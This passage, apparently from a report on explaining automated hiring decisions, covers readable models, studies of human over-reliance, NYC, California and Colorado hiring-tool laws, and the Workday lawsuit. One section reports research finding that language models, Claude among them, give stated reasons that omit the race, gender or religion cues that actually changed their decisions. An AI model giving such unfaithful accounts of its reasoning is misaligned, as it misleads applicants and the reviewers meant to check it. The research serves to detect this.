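To give better advice, an employer would need to know whether the applicant could afford a course or had children to look after. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because a company would have to intrude on people's privacy to give them advice that respects their autonomy. The company would also gain power over them by choosing which changes to mention.

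Companies could instead let applicants try out changes, perhaps on a website that recalculates the score. With a tool as simple as ours, this would reveal the whole formula. Adding one year of experience would raise the score by 0.4, and testing two more changes would reveal the other weights. Companies that regard their formulas as trade secrets are unlikely to offer this voluntarily.

### Models simple enough to read

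Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should use models people can understand directly instead of building complicated ones and explaining them afterwards. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that explaining black-box models tends to perpetuate bad practices and could seriously harm society.

A good logical argument supports this position. If an explanation is simpler than a model but matches it in every case, the employer could use the explanation instead of the model. If it doesn't match in every case, it is wrong about some applicants, and those applicants can't tell that their explanation is wrong.

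The usual objection to readable formulas is that complicated models predict better, which Aas and colleagues say is currently true in many applications. An employer might reasonably accept a less readable tool if it picked much better workers. But many employers never find out how rejected applicants would have performed, so they often can't show that the results justify the extra complexity. Readable formulas are less practical if the tool has to assess a whole CV or a recorded interview, because somebody first has to turn the text or speech into a few numbers, and that step can be as hard to explain as a complicated model.

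Our example shows that reading a formula doesn't settle which reason was the main one, but it does let the applicant make any comparison she likes. She could work out that her year out of work made the difference and object to a rule that takes 0.8 points from people who cared for a child.

But people can also misjudge a model they understand. Wachter and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Grgić-Hlača and others in which algorithms became less accurate and slightly more racially biased when they mainly used inputs that people considered fair. An input can look harmless and still be closely correlated with race, so a readable formula needs a bias audit too.

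### Language models that write their own reasons

Some employers now use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read a CV and decide whether to interview the candidate. The model can also write out its reasons, often before its answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. These reasons read like a recruiter's notes, but they may be plausible and still leave out what affected the decision, so having them doesn't necessarily remove the need for LIME and SHAP. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that affected the decision.

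Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this with real CVs from information technology workers. They changed only the names, to suggest that a candidate was Black or White, male or female. They also told the models in various ways not to discriminate.

In a simple version of the task, these instructions nearly eliminated the bias. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as the employer's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Asking the models for reasons removed the racial bias in one version of the test, but the bias returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

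Karvonen and Marks searched the stated reasons for keywords and had another model review them, and found no mention of race or gender. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason before answering. Its decision on 63 CVs changed when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it never acknowledged either factor in its reasoning.

Some of those 63 changes may have been due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. But chance alone wouldn't favour one group, and interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. The test left out detailed job descriptions, which real employers would normally include.

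The direction of the bias is surprising because the language models in the American experiment by Wilson and colleagues mostly favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs. The two studies used different models and tasks. Wilson and colleagues had models rank candidates against each other, while Karvonen and Marks asked for a yes or no on each candidate. An employer therefore can't assume that a new model is biased in the same direction as an old one, or that instructions against bias will work for its own vacancies.

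Karvonen and Marks knew which biases they were looking for. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model suggests factors that might affect a decision, and software creates pairs of applications that differ in only one of them. If the difference changes significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other, the researchers conclude that the factor affects decisions. They call such a factor an "unverbalized bias" if the tested model cites it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

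They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, five of the models had an unstated preference for women, and five for candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. Most of these preferences changed interview rates by 3 to 5 percentage points. One model also preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. In loan decisions, some models favoured applicants who wrote formally or seemed more proficient in English.

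A false explanation can be convincing. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that was identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religion. In the rejection, it called the applicant's debts relative to income an insurmountable problem, but in the approval it said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would satisfy a reviewer who saw only one application.

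About a third of the biases had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, so some may not be real. The software sometimes changed more than it was meant to, and a quality check removed 42% of the proposed factors for this reason. The hiring test covered only a software engineering job. Arcuschin and colleagues also use "bias" to mean any systematic effect, and some of the effects could be legitimate. But when they planted biases in a model and told it to hide them, the method found 85% of the biases and always got the direction right.

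Some models' answers disclose more than others. One factor related to race appeared in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok's answers sometimes described a candidate's background as an advantage and sometimes as irrelevant. A reviewer can question such statements, but they don't make the decision fair, and race may still influence a decision when the model's answer describes it as irrelevant.

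It is unclear whether better training will solve the problem. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, state their biases significantly more often. Arcuschin and colleagues compared one such model with a related model trained differently and found the same number of unstated biases in both. All these tests used models that developers have since replaced, so an employer should test the model it uses.

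Recruiters also invent reasons after the fact, as Zerilli and colleagues argued. But an employer can test software in an afternoon by giving it the same CV a thousand times under different names, which a recruiter would notice. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach to estimate how much weight a language model gives to each criterion. The researchers, who work at Malt, an online marketplace for freelancers, systematically vary the features of freelancers' profiles and measure how the model's evaluations change. The result is something like the formula in our example, and it is based on the model's behavior rather than on its own explanations.

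EU law requires a company to explain what it "actually applied", and a model's explanation of its own decision is weak evidence of that.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

A faithful explanation is useful to a reviewer only if it helps her tell good results from bad ones. It could instead strengthen her automation bias and lead her to rely too much on the tool. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, some remedies for over-reliance encourage people to consider the evidence themselves, while others, including explanations, try to help them understand the system and its reliability.

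The evidence on whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice is mixed. *ReviseMate* (2025), on a tool for researchers responding to peer reviews, summarises earlier findings that explanations make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation but do little to reduce over-reliance. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), on AI in tutoring, cites studies in which AI errors misled people, especially when the explanations were too complex or didn't make uncertainty clear. But it also cites an experiment in which explanations of causes helped people recognise when the AI was unreliable. People in that experiment were more likely to question the AI when its written and visual explanations conflicted, and wrong explanations misled them more when given in both forms.

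An AI's answers alone can have a similar effect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, where human judgment should have been most useful. The AI was right about 46 and wrong about 76. Seeing its leading answers made people much more accurate when it was right, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when people worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. None of these studies tested recruiters, so they offer only indirect evidence about hiring.

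An explanation that makes a reviewer trust a tool more can reduce the total number of mistakes. The reviewer in an earlier example corrected 30 of the tool's 100 errors but introduced 45 new ones, leaving 115 mistakes. Suppose explanations make her trust the tool more, so that she corrects only 20 errors but wrongly overrides only 18 correct results. The total falls to 100 − 20 + 18 = 98. The employer would call this a success, although she misses ten more of the tool's errors than before. To find out whether explanations help a reviewer detect errors, researchers have to measure her performance separately on the tool's right and wrong results.

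An explanation probably helps most when the reviewer can check it against something else. Suppose our applicant has an equivalent certificate from another country that the software didn't recognise when it read her CV. If the tool reports that she lost 1.5 points for having no certificate, a recruiter with the CV open can find the mistake and correct her score to 2.3. If a language model writes that she seems "less suited to the role", the recruiter has nothing specific to check. The hotline screeners in Allegheny County had records to check but no explanation, and still did well.

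*ReviseMate* describes another promising approach, in which people make their own decision before they see the AI's. A recruiter could read the CV and record her view, and only then see the score and the reasons for it. A persuasive explanation couldn't influence that first judgment, and the employer could see how often the recruiter changed her mind. But doing this for every application would take about as long as hiring without the software, so an employer might limit it to scores near the pass mark and a random sample of the rest. Our applicant, with a score of 0.8, would then get this kind of review only if she were in the sample.

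## When human review takes a hiring tool outside the law in New York, California and Colorado

New York City, California and Colorado all regulate automated hiring tools, but in all three a tool can fall outside the rules if a person plays a large enough part in the decision. Whether recruiters rely on a score can therefore determine whether the law covers the software that produced it. The three jurisdictions measure the person's part in different ways.

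Suppose software gives an applicant for an office job a match score of 58 out of 100. The recruiter sees the score, reads the applicant's CV, interviews her and turns her down.

| Law | Words that decide coverage | Does the law cover the recruiter's tool? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | Only if the score outweighs every other criterion or overrules her own view |
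| California, privacy regulations | "replace" or "substantially replace" | No, if she understands the score, weighs the other evidence and is free to decide either way |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | Yes, unless the employer can show that her review was independent |

### New York City and the weight of the score

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. The law applies to software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or ranking, which an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

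The department's rules cover an employer only if it relies on the output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached from other evidence. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of substantial assistance, which would include a score that counts for a third of a decision.

The law covers the tool if the recruiter gives the score 40% of the weight and the CV and interview 30% each, but not if she gives the score 30% and the other two 35% each. Most recruiters don't use percentages, so an employer can usually say that the interview mattered more than the score, and an outsider would find this hard to disprove. The third test could still apply if the recruiter liked the applicant and rejected her only because of her score of 58.

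The answer may differ for applicants she never met. If the employer had 1,000 applications and the software discarded the 600 lowest-ranked before anyone opened a CV, the employer relied on its output alone for those 600.

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it, and must publish a summary of the results. It must also notify candidates who live in New York City at least ten business days in advance and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The employer doesn't have to offer an alternative selection process, but if it does, the notice must explain how to request it.

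### What the bias audit calculates

The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool itself decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

For example, if 400 men apply and the tool advances 160 of them, their selection rate is 160 / 400 = 40%. If it advances 90 of 300 women, their rate is 30%. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under a long-standing federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though it may have to defend itself under discrimination law.

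If the tool only gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. Suppose 200 White and 100 Black applicants took an assessment, and 110 of the White applicants (55%) and 40 of the Black applicants (40%) scored above the median. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 0.73. But if the employer interviews only the top 30 scorers, and 27 of them are White and 3 are Black, the interview rates are 13.5% and 3%, and their ratio is 0.22. A correctly calculated audit could therefore miss most of the disparity in interviews.

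The required calculations also leave out age, disability and the recruiter's final choices. Gaudeul and colleagues wanted employers to check those choices too.

The exemption for tools given less weight is hard to defend on the evidence. It makes sense only if a person who also considers other factors will correct the tool's bias, and participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues largely failed to do that. An employer in New York could use such a tool without an audit if it gave the score slightly less weight than the interview.

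### How many employers comply

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 bias audits (4.6% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs didn't "substantially assist" anyone. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt. The title refers to this problem.

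In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported on the department's enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about these tools never reached the right department. The department also checked 32 companies itself and found one that wasn't complying. The auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

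It is not surprising that there were only two complaints in two years, because a candidate who receives no notice has no reason to think that software scored her. The employers who ignore the law most completely are therefore the least likely to face a complaint. The fines are also small, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, although each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation.

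### California and the involved human

California's privacy agency finalised its regulations in September 2025, and businesses already using automated tools for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *California Leads The Way In Consumer-Facing AI Regulation* quotes the final definition, which covers technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". Significant decisions include hiring and, unlike in Colorado, offers of work to independent contractors. California's SB 947, which covers firing and discipline, is a separate law.

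"Substantially replace" means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved under the regulations, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. IAPP's *Algorithmic Bosses*, a presentation for privacy professionals, describes meaningful review in much the same way and adds that rubber-stamping doesn't count.

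Our recruiter read the CV, held an interview and could have hired the applicant, so she meets the last two conditions. Meeting the first depends on whether anyone told her what the score means. If she thinks 58 is the applicant's chance of doing well in the job, but it measures how closely the wording of the CV resembles the advert, she doesn't know how to interpret it. The law could then cover the employer even though she interviewed the applicant conscientiously. The requirement is sensible, because someone who misunderstands a score can't tell how much to discount it.

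An earlier draft also covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, which might well have included her tool. The final text excludes her tool from the automated-decision rules. The applicant has no right under these rules to be notified before the tool is used or to ask how it worked in her case.

If the software alone had rejected her, she would have had both. The employer would also have had to assess the tool's risks in advance and let her opt out of it, though the opt-out has large exceptions. An employer doesn't have to offer it if applicants can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Nor does an employer have to offer it if the tool is used only to judge ability to do the job, works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many employers will probably rely on one of these exceptions.

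California's test is better than New York's. A recruiter's knowledge, evidence and authority are a much more reliable guide to whether she could recognise a bad score than the weight the score carries among other criteria. California's three conditions are close to those the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied to Uber's reviewers, and neither sets a minimum review time.

But the employer is the first to judge its own recruiters, as in New York, and the candidates it leaves out are never told. The rules also bind only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the California and Colorado thresholds "vastly different" and notes that many systems may fall outside California's rules for this reason.

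### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's broad 2024 AI law, which never took effect, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026 the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which mostly deals with notice, correction of data and human review. Senators introduced the bill on 1 May, both chambers had passed it by large majorities by 12 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

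Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers a tool that an employer uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be "a non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. Incidental and clerical uses don't count.

The first part is easy to satisfy compared with New York's rules. A score that counts for 30% of a decision is plainly more than trivial, even if the interview counts for more. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the act has "no categorical human-review exception", so an employer isn't exempt just because somebody looks at each output before deciding.

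The act excludes software that only summarises or organises information for a person, as long as it doesn't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. This exclusion may be hard to apply to language models. A CV summary that omits the applicant's only relevant certificate can hurt her chances more than a low score would, even though it contains no score.

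The act covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, so it probably gives no rights to someone applying to drive for Uber as a contractor. Hospitals and insurers are exempt from much of the act when they deal with patients and policyholders, but not when they hire. The state's position in October was that the act doesn't bind state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). If so, someone applying for a clerk's job at a county office has fewer rights under the act than someone applying to a bank.

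### A score that the recruiter has seen

The act lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" through rules, which the Colorado Department of Law adopted on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text at length. Under Rule 6.2, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a hiring decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision.

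Our recruiter saw the 58, so the state presumes that it influenced her, even if she disagreed with it or gave it no more weight than the interview. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), another law firm's guide, lists two more ways for a tool to fall under the rules. The employer may use the tool's output to filter, organise or narrow the information that people consider, or may let the tool decide without meaningful human involvement. The first would cover software that hides the bottom 600 applications from the recruiter, even though she never sees their scores.

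An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, the rules list evidence that this person:

- carried out an independent review of substantial information other than the tool's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the expertise to conduct her own review;
- reached a decision that was not consistent with the output.

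The rules give an example very like our case, in which a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score during the decision. The manager can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review". A manager who hires the person at the top of a ranked list without looking at anything else has no evidence to rebut it with.

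So human review can take a tool outside the law in Colorado too, but the employer needs evidence before it can treat the tool as exempt, much as Uber needed evidence of its reviewers' work in Amsterdam. In New York and California, an employer can decide privately that its recruiter did enough, and a regulator would have to discover the tool and then show that the recruiter had not.

Many employers would currently struggle to meet this burden. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how she reached a decision. "We tracked how fast. We never tracked how," Staney says. Suppose a recruiter had two hours to reduce 40 ranked applicants to five, then interviewed each of the five for 45 minutes. She had only three minutes per CV, so the employer may not be able to show that she reviewed the 35 she rejected at this stage independently of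 their scores. It has a much better case for the four she rejected after an interview.

### Whether the evidence proves the right thing

The listed evidence concerns how the recruiter worked, but the act's test is whether the score affected the outcome. A recruiter can spend an hour on an application, with full authority and every document open, and still be a little less impressed by the interview because she knew the score was 58. If that changed her decision, the score affected the outcome, even though the employer could probably provide all the listed evidence.

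The employer could have the recruiter record a firm decision before she sees the score, or hide the scores from interviewers altogether. Either would be stronger evidence than a note that says she "considered all the information", and the presumption gives employers a reason to do this that neither of the other laws provides.

The last item on the list is less useful. A recruiter who rejects an applicant with a score of 95 has obviously not followed the tool, but the people most likely to challenge a rejection are those with low scores, whose rejections match their scores. If the employer is allowed to cite other cases in which the recruiter overrode the tool, it has a reason to get a few overrides on record, whether or not they were right.

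Rebutting the presumption only determines whether the act covers the tool. A tool the act does not cover can still discriminate, and state and federal discrimination law applies either way.

### What the rejected applicant gets

If the employer can't rebut the presumption, it has to follow the act's procedure. Before the decision, it must tell applicants that it uses a covered tool. A prominent link near the application form is enough. After a rejection, it has 30 days to send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the tool's role in it, and instructions for finding out more and exercising her rights.

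She can then ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. Staney reports that the rules give the employer 15 days to answer. She can also correct factual errors in her data, which would have helped Catherine Taylor, whose file listed another woman's drug charges. But the act doesn't require an employer to correct an opinion, a prediction or a score, so our applicant can't use it to make the employer raise her score of 58.

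The act requires less explanation than the EU's Court of Justice did in Dun & Bradstreet. The employer must disclose the tool's role and the categories of data, but the act doesn't expressly entitle the applicant to her score, the weights or an account of what would have changed the result. An employer could perhaps comply by writing that software assessed her work history and that a recruiter considered its assessment before rejecting her. She would learn that a tool was involved, which is more than most applicants learn now, but not that the software had missed her certificate.

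The employer may also withhold trade secrets if it tells her that it has done so. Unlike in the EU, the employer decides what counts as a trade secret, at least until the attorney general investigates.

### The human review in Colorado

The applicant's most valuable right is to ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, which the act defines in more detail than the other two laws do. The employer must designate a reviewer who is trained for the task and has the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand what the output is for, its important limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors behind it.

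This last requirement entitles the reviewer to know the principal factors behind the applicant's score. The statute doesn't expressly give the applicant the same right, even though she is more likely to know whether those factors are wrong. A careful reviewer could solve this by asking the applicant about them.

According to Staney, the employer must confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in it. The ban makes the review more independent than the original decision. The reviewer has to read the CV herself instead of an AI summary, and if the software scored a recorded interview, she presumably has to watch the recording.

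This may not make the decisions more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when AI was better than people at a task, people and AI together tended to do worse than the AI alone. A person working without AI may do worse still. The ban is easiest to justify for mistakes that original documents can expose, such as a qualification the software failed to read. It is harder to justify on grounds of accuracy if an applicant complains only that the software underestimated how well she would do in the job.

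The timetable doesn't suit hiring very well. If the employer rejects the applicant on 1 March 2027, it can wait until 31 March to tell her about the tool's role. If she asks for a review that day, it has until 15 May to finish. By then it will probably have filled the job, which the act doesn't require it to keep open.

### When a review costs too much

Employers have to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules list factors for deciding what is reasonable, including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, whether it is technically feasible and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence.

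These factors could support different conclusions for a large employer. In the ICO's example, a company receives 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If a tenth of the 9,900 unsuccessful applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the employer needs 990 × 0.5 = 495 hours. That is more than half the time it would have taken to spend five minutes reading each application at the start. The employer could argue that it bought the software to avoid this work.

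That argument shouldn't succeed too easily, because it would protect employers most when they relied most on the software. A firm with 30 applicants could hardly claim that it had no time to look at three of them again. The claim would be stronger from a firm that had rejected thousands of people without reading their applications, even though those people had received less human attention. The list also includes the potential harm to applicants, and the weight the attorney general gives it will determine whether the right is of much use to applicants at large employers.

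The estimate also depends on how many people ask for a review. If 1% of unsuccessful applicants do, the reviews take about 50 hours, which few companies with 100 vacancies could call unreasonable.

### Objections from business and from privacy groups

The rules went through two earlier drafts. With the first, in August, the department invited comments on how to define "materially influence". The second, on 6 October, used a standard closer to California's but added a presumption that companies could rebut, according to National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026). The department held a hearing on 26 October, and business and privacy groups responded to the October version.

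In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, thought that several provisions went further than the statute. It wanted the department to narrow the presumption of material influence to match the statutory standard.

The act weakens part of this objection by expressly allowing the attorney general to adopt "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators" for this definition. A presumption can still go too far. If a manager glances at a score after eight hours of interviews, it seems a stretch to presume that the score affected the outcome. The employer also has to keep records to prove that the law doesn't apply to it, which is a real burden for a small firm whose manager already reads every CV. But letting each employer decide whether it is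 covered, with no way for outsiders to check, can lead to the problems seen in New York.

The Chamber also asked for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules are published, a grace period or staged deadlines, and a published estimate of compliance costs. The department had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber replied that this statement wasn't binding. It wanted the policy written into the rules, with a chance for companies to correct isolated errors.

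The Chamber has a point about timing. The department adopted the rules 43 days before the act takes effect, and an employer that has to retrain recruiters, rewrite notices and get documentation from its vendor may need longer. The act partly makes up for this by giving companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue, if he thinks correction is possible. He doesn't have to allow this period for knowing or repeated violations, and the provision expires in 2030.

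Privacy and consumer groups, by contrast, asked for stronger rules. In July, EPIC (2026) answered the department's questions about the meaning of "materially influence". EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, made their request for stronger rules in October, and a lawyer from EPIC testified at the hearing.

A good argument for a stronger rule is that applicants may need information even when the recruiter has done everything properly. Suppose our recruiter can prove an hour of independent work, so the act no longer covers the tool. If the score was based on another woman's employment history, and the recruiter read the same wrong history in the applicant's file, she would have repeated the error despite her careful review. The applicant would have no right under the act to learn about the score or the error. A rule covering every score a recruiter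 sees would give the applicant at least a notice and the chance to correct her data. It would also require disclosures about scores that made no difference, which the legislature apparently wanted to avoid when it limited the act to material influence.

### Who will enforce Colorado's law

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and it gives applicants no new right to sue. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the department would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. New York's experience suggests that this is very little for a law whose enforcement requires questioning employers' accounts of how their recruiters work. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year on how many cases the office brought and how many chances to correct violations it offered, so the public will be able to see if it rarely enforces the act.

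For now, the attorney general can't enforce the act. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging it in federal court in *xAI v. Weiser*. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, which would be until 17 December 2026, to ask the court to block the act. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the ruling on that request. The law firm adds that xAI might not file.

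The order does not change the start date of 1 January 2027, so employers will still have duties under the act from then on. But because only the attorney general can enforce those duties, an applicant whose employer ignores them during the delay can do little under the act except complain to his office. The applicant can still sue under the discrimination laws, which SB 26-189 leaves in place.

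## The lawsuits against Workday and Eightfold

Rejected applicants in the United States have begun to challenge hiring software under laws much older than Colorado's act. One group is suing Workday, a large supplier of recruitment software, for discrimination. Another is suing Eightfold AI, which scores candidates, under a 1970 law on consumer reports. Neither law requires employers to explain rejections the way American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s.

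### The reasons a lender has to give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress added a duty to give reasons. A lender that refuses an application generally has 30 days to tell the applicant, and must either state its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the act, the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score or didn't meet internal standards.

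A lender that uses a scoring formula can compare a rejected applicant with others to find where she lost the most points. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her, but the lender may not leave out a main reason because it looks odd. If the age of the car counted most against a car loan, the lender has to tell her, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying the money.

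The commentary also covers decisions made partly by software and partly by people. If the applicant fails on her score, the lender's reasons must come from the score, but if she passes and a loan officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from what the officer considered. Adding a human reviewer therefore changes which reasons the lender must give her but doesn't remove the duty to give them, whereas under the hiring rules in New York and California, adding a reviewer can remove the duty.

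The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In May 2022 it said that a lender can't excuse vague reasons by saying its model is too complicated to understand. Lenders that use a separate method to approximate the reasons for a model's decisions must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models. In September 2023 the CFPB said that lenders using the sample form, which lists common reasons to tick, can't tick the nearest reason if it isn't the real one. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, for example, "purchasing history" is too vague, and the lender should give details such as the type of shop.

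The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so its earlier circulars no longer reliably show what it will enforce. Creditors' duty to give specific reasons still applies because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. Job applicants have no general federal right of this kind, so those who want to know why software turned them down have to bring their complaint under some other law.

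### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, lost his IT job around 2017 and has described struggling with anxiety and depression while he looked for another. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected for all of them. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him think "this is not a human," he says in an interview quoted in Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*.

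In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination by race, age and disability. His case was complicated by federal employment discrimination law, which applies mainly to employers, employment agencies and unions. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint. In July 2024 she rejected his revised arguments that Workday was an employment agency and had discriminated intentionally, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case. But she let him argue that Workday was an agent acting on the employers' behalf.

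Employers have traditionally decided for themselves which applicants to turn away first. If they hand that decision to Workday's software, Workday may be making it for them. Lin distinguished this from using software that only applies an employer's own criteria, which she compared to using a spreadsheet. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and refused to interview the older ones, the company that made the spreadsheet software wouldn't be liable.

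Lin decided only that Mobley's allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* overstates her ruling by saying she held that Workday acted as an agent.

Lin relied partly on the number of rejections and their timing, since some came outside business hours and within an hour of his application. This was a fair reason to let him look for evidence, but it does little to show whether a model was biased. If an employer's form asked whether he held a particular licence, answering no could also have produced a rejection at 1:30 in the morning. By her reasoning, Workday wouldn't be liable for that, because the employer would have set the rule.

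### A neutral practice with unequal results

Mobley's surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral screens out a protected group more often than others. Workers don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The power company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than White ones, and it couldn't show that either requirement measured ability to do the work. An employer can generally defend a practice by showing that the job requires it or, under the age discrimination law, that it is based on a reasonable factor other than age.

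According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Lin refused in June 2026 to dismiss a claim that Workday's software filters people out using indirect signs such as gaps in employment, which could count against those who have been ill. To win such a claim, applicants have to show a significant difference between groups, identify a practice and prove that it caused the difference.

Federal age discrimination law lets people sue together in a "collective", which each person must choose to join. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed one for people aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020. They can join only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either the employer received that result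 or Workday rejected them automatically.

Members of the collective don't have to show that they were qualified for the job, or that the employer gave the score much weight. In Lin's view, the injury was having to compete on unequal terms. That is enough to ask for an order against the practice, though a claim for damages may require more. A score that counts for 30% of a decision may not need New York's bias audit, but the people it affected could still belong to the collective.

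Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that an allegation of widespread discrimination was no reason not to notify the people affected about the case. By October 2026, just over 15,000 people had joined, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

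The collective also depends on an unsettled point of law. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that only employees, not job applicants, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age law. Lin disagrees. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If an appeals court sides with Workday, the federal age claims will fail even if the software is biased.

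### What discovery can find out

Lawsuits also give applicants access to discovery, in which each side must answer questions and hand over relevant documents. Workday denied that its software recommended anyone. But in its written answers, it described Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an applicant's skills with those in the job advert and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

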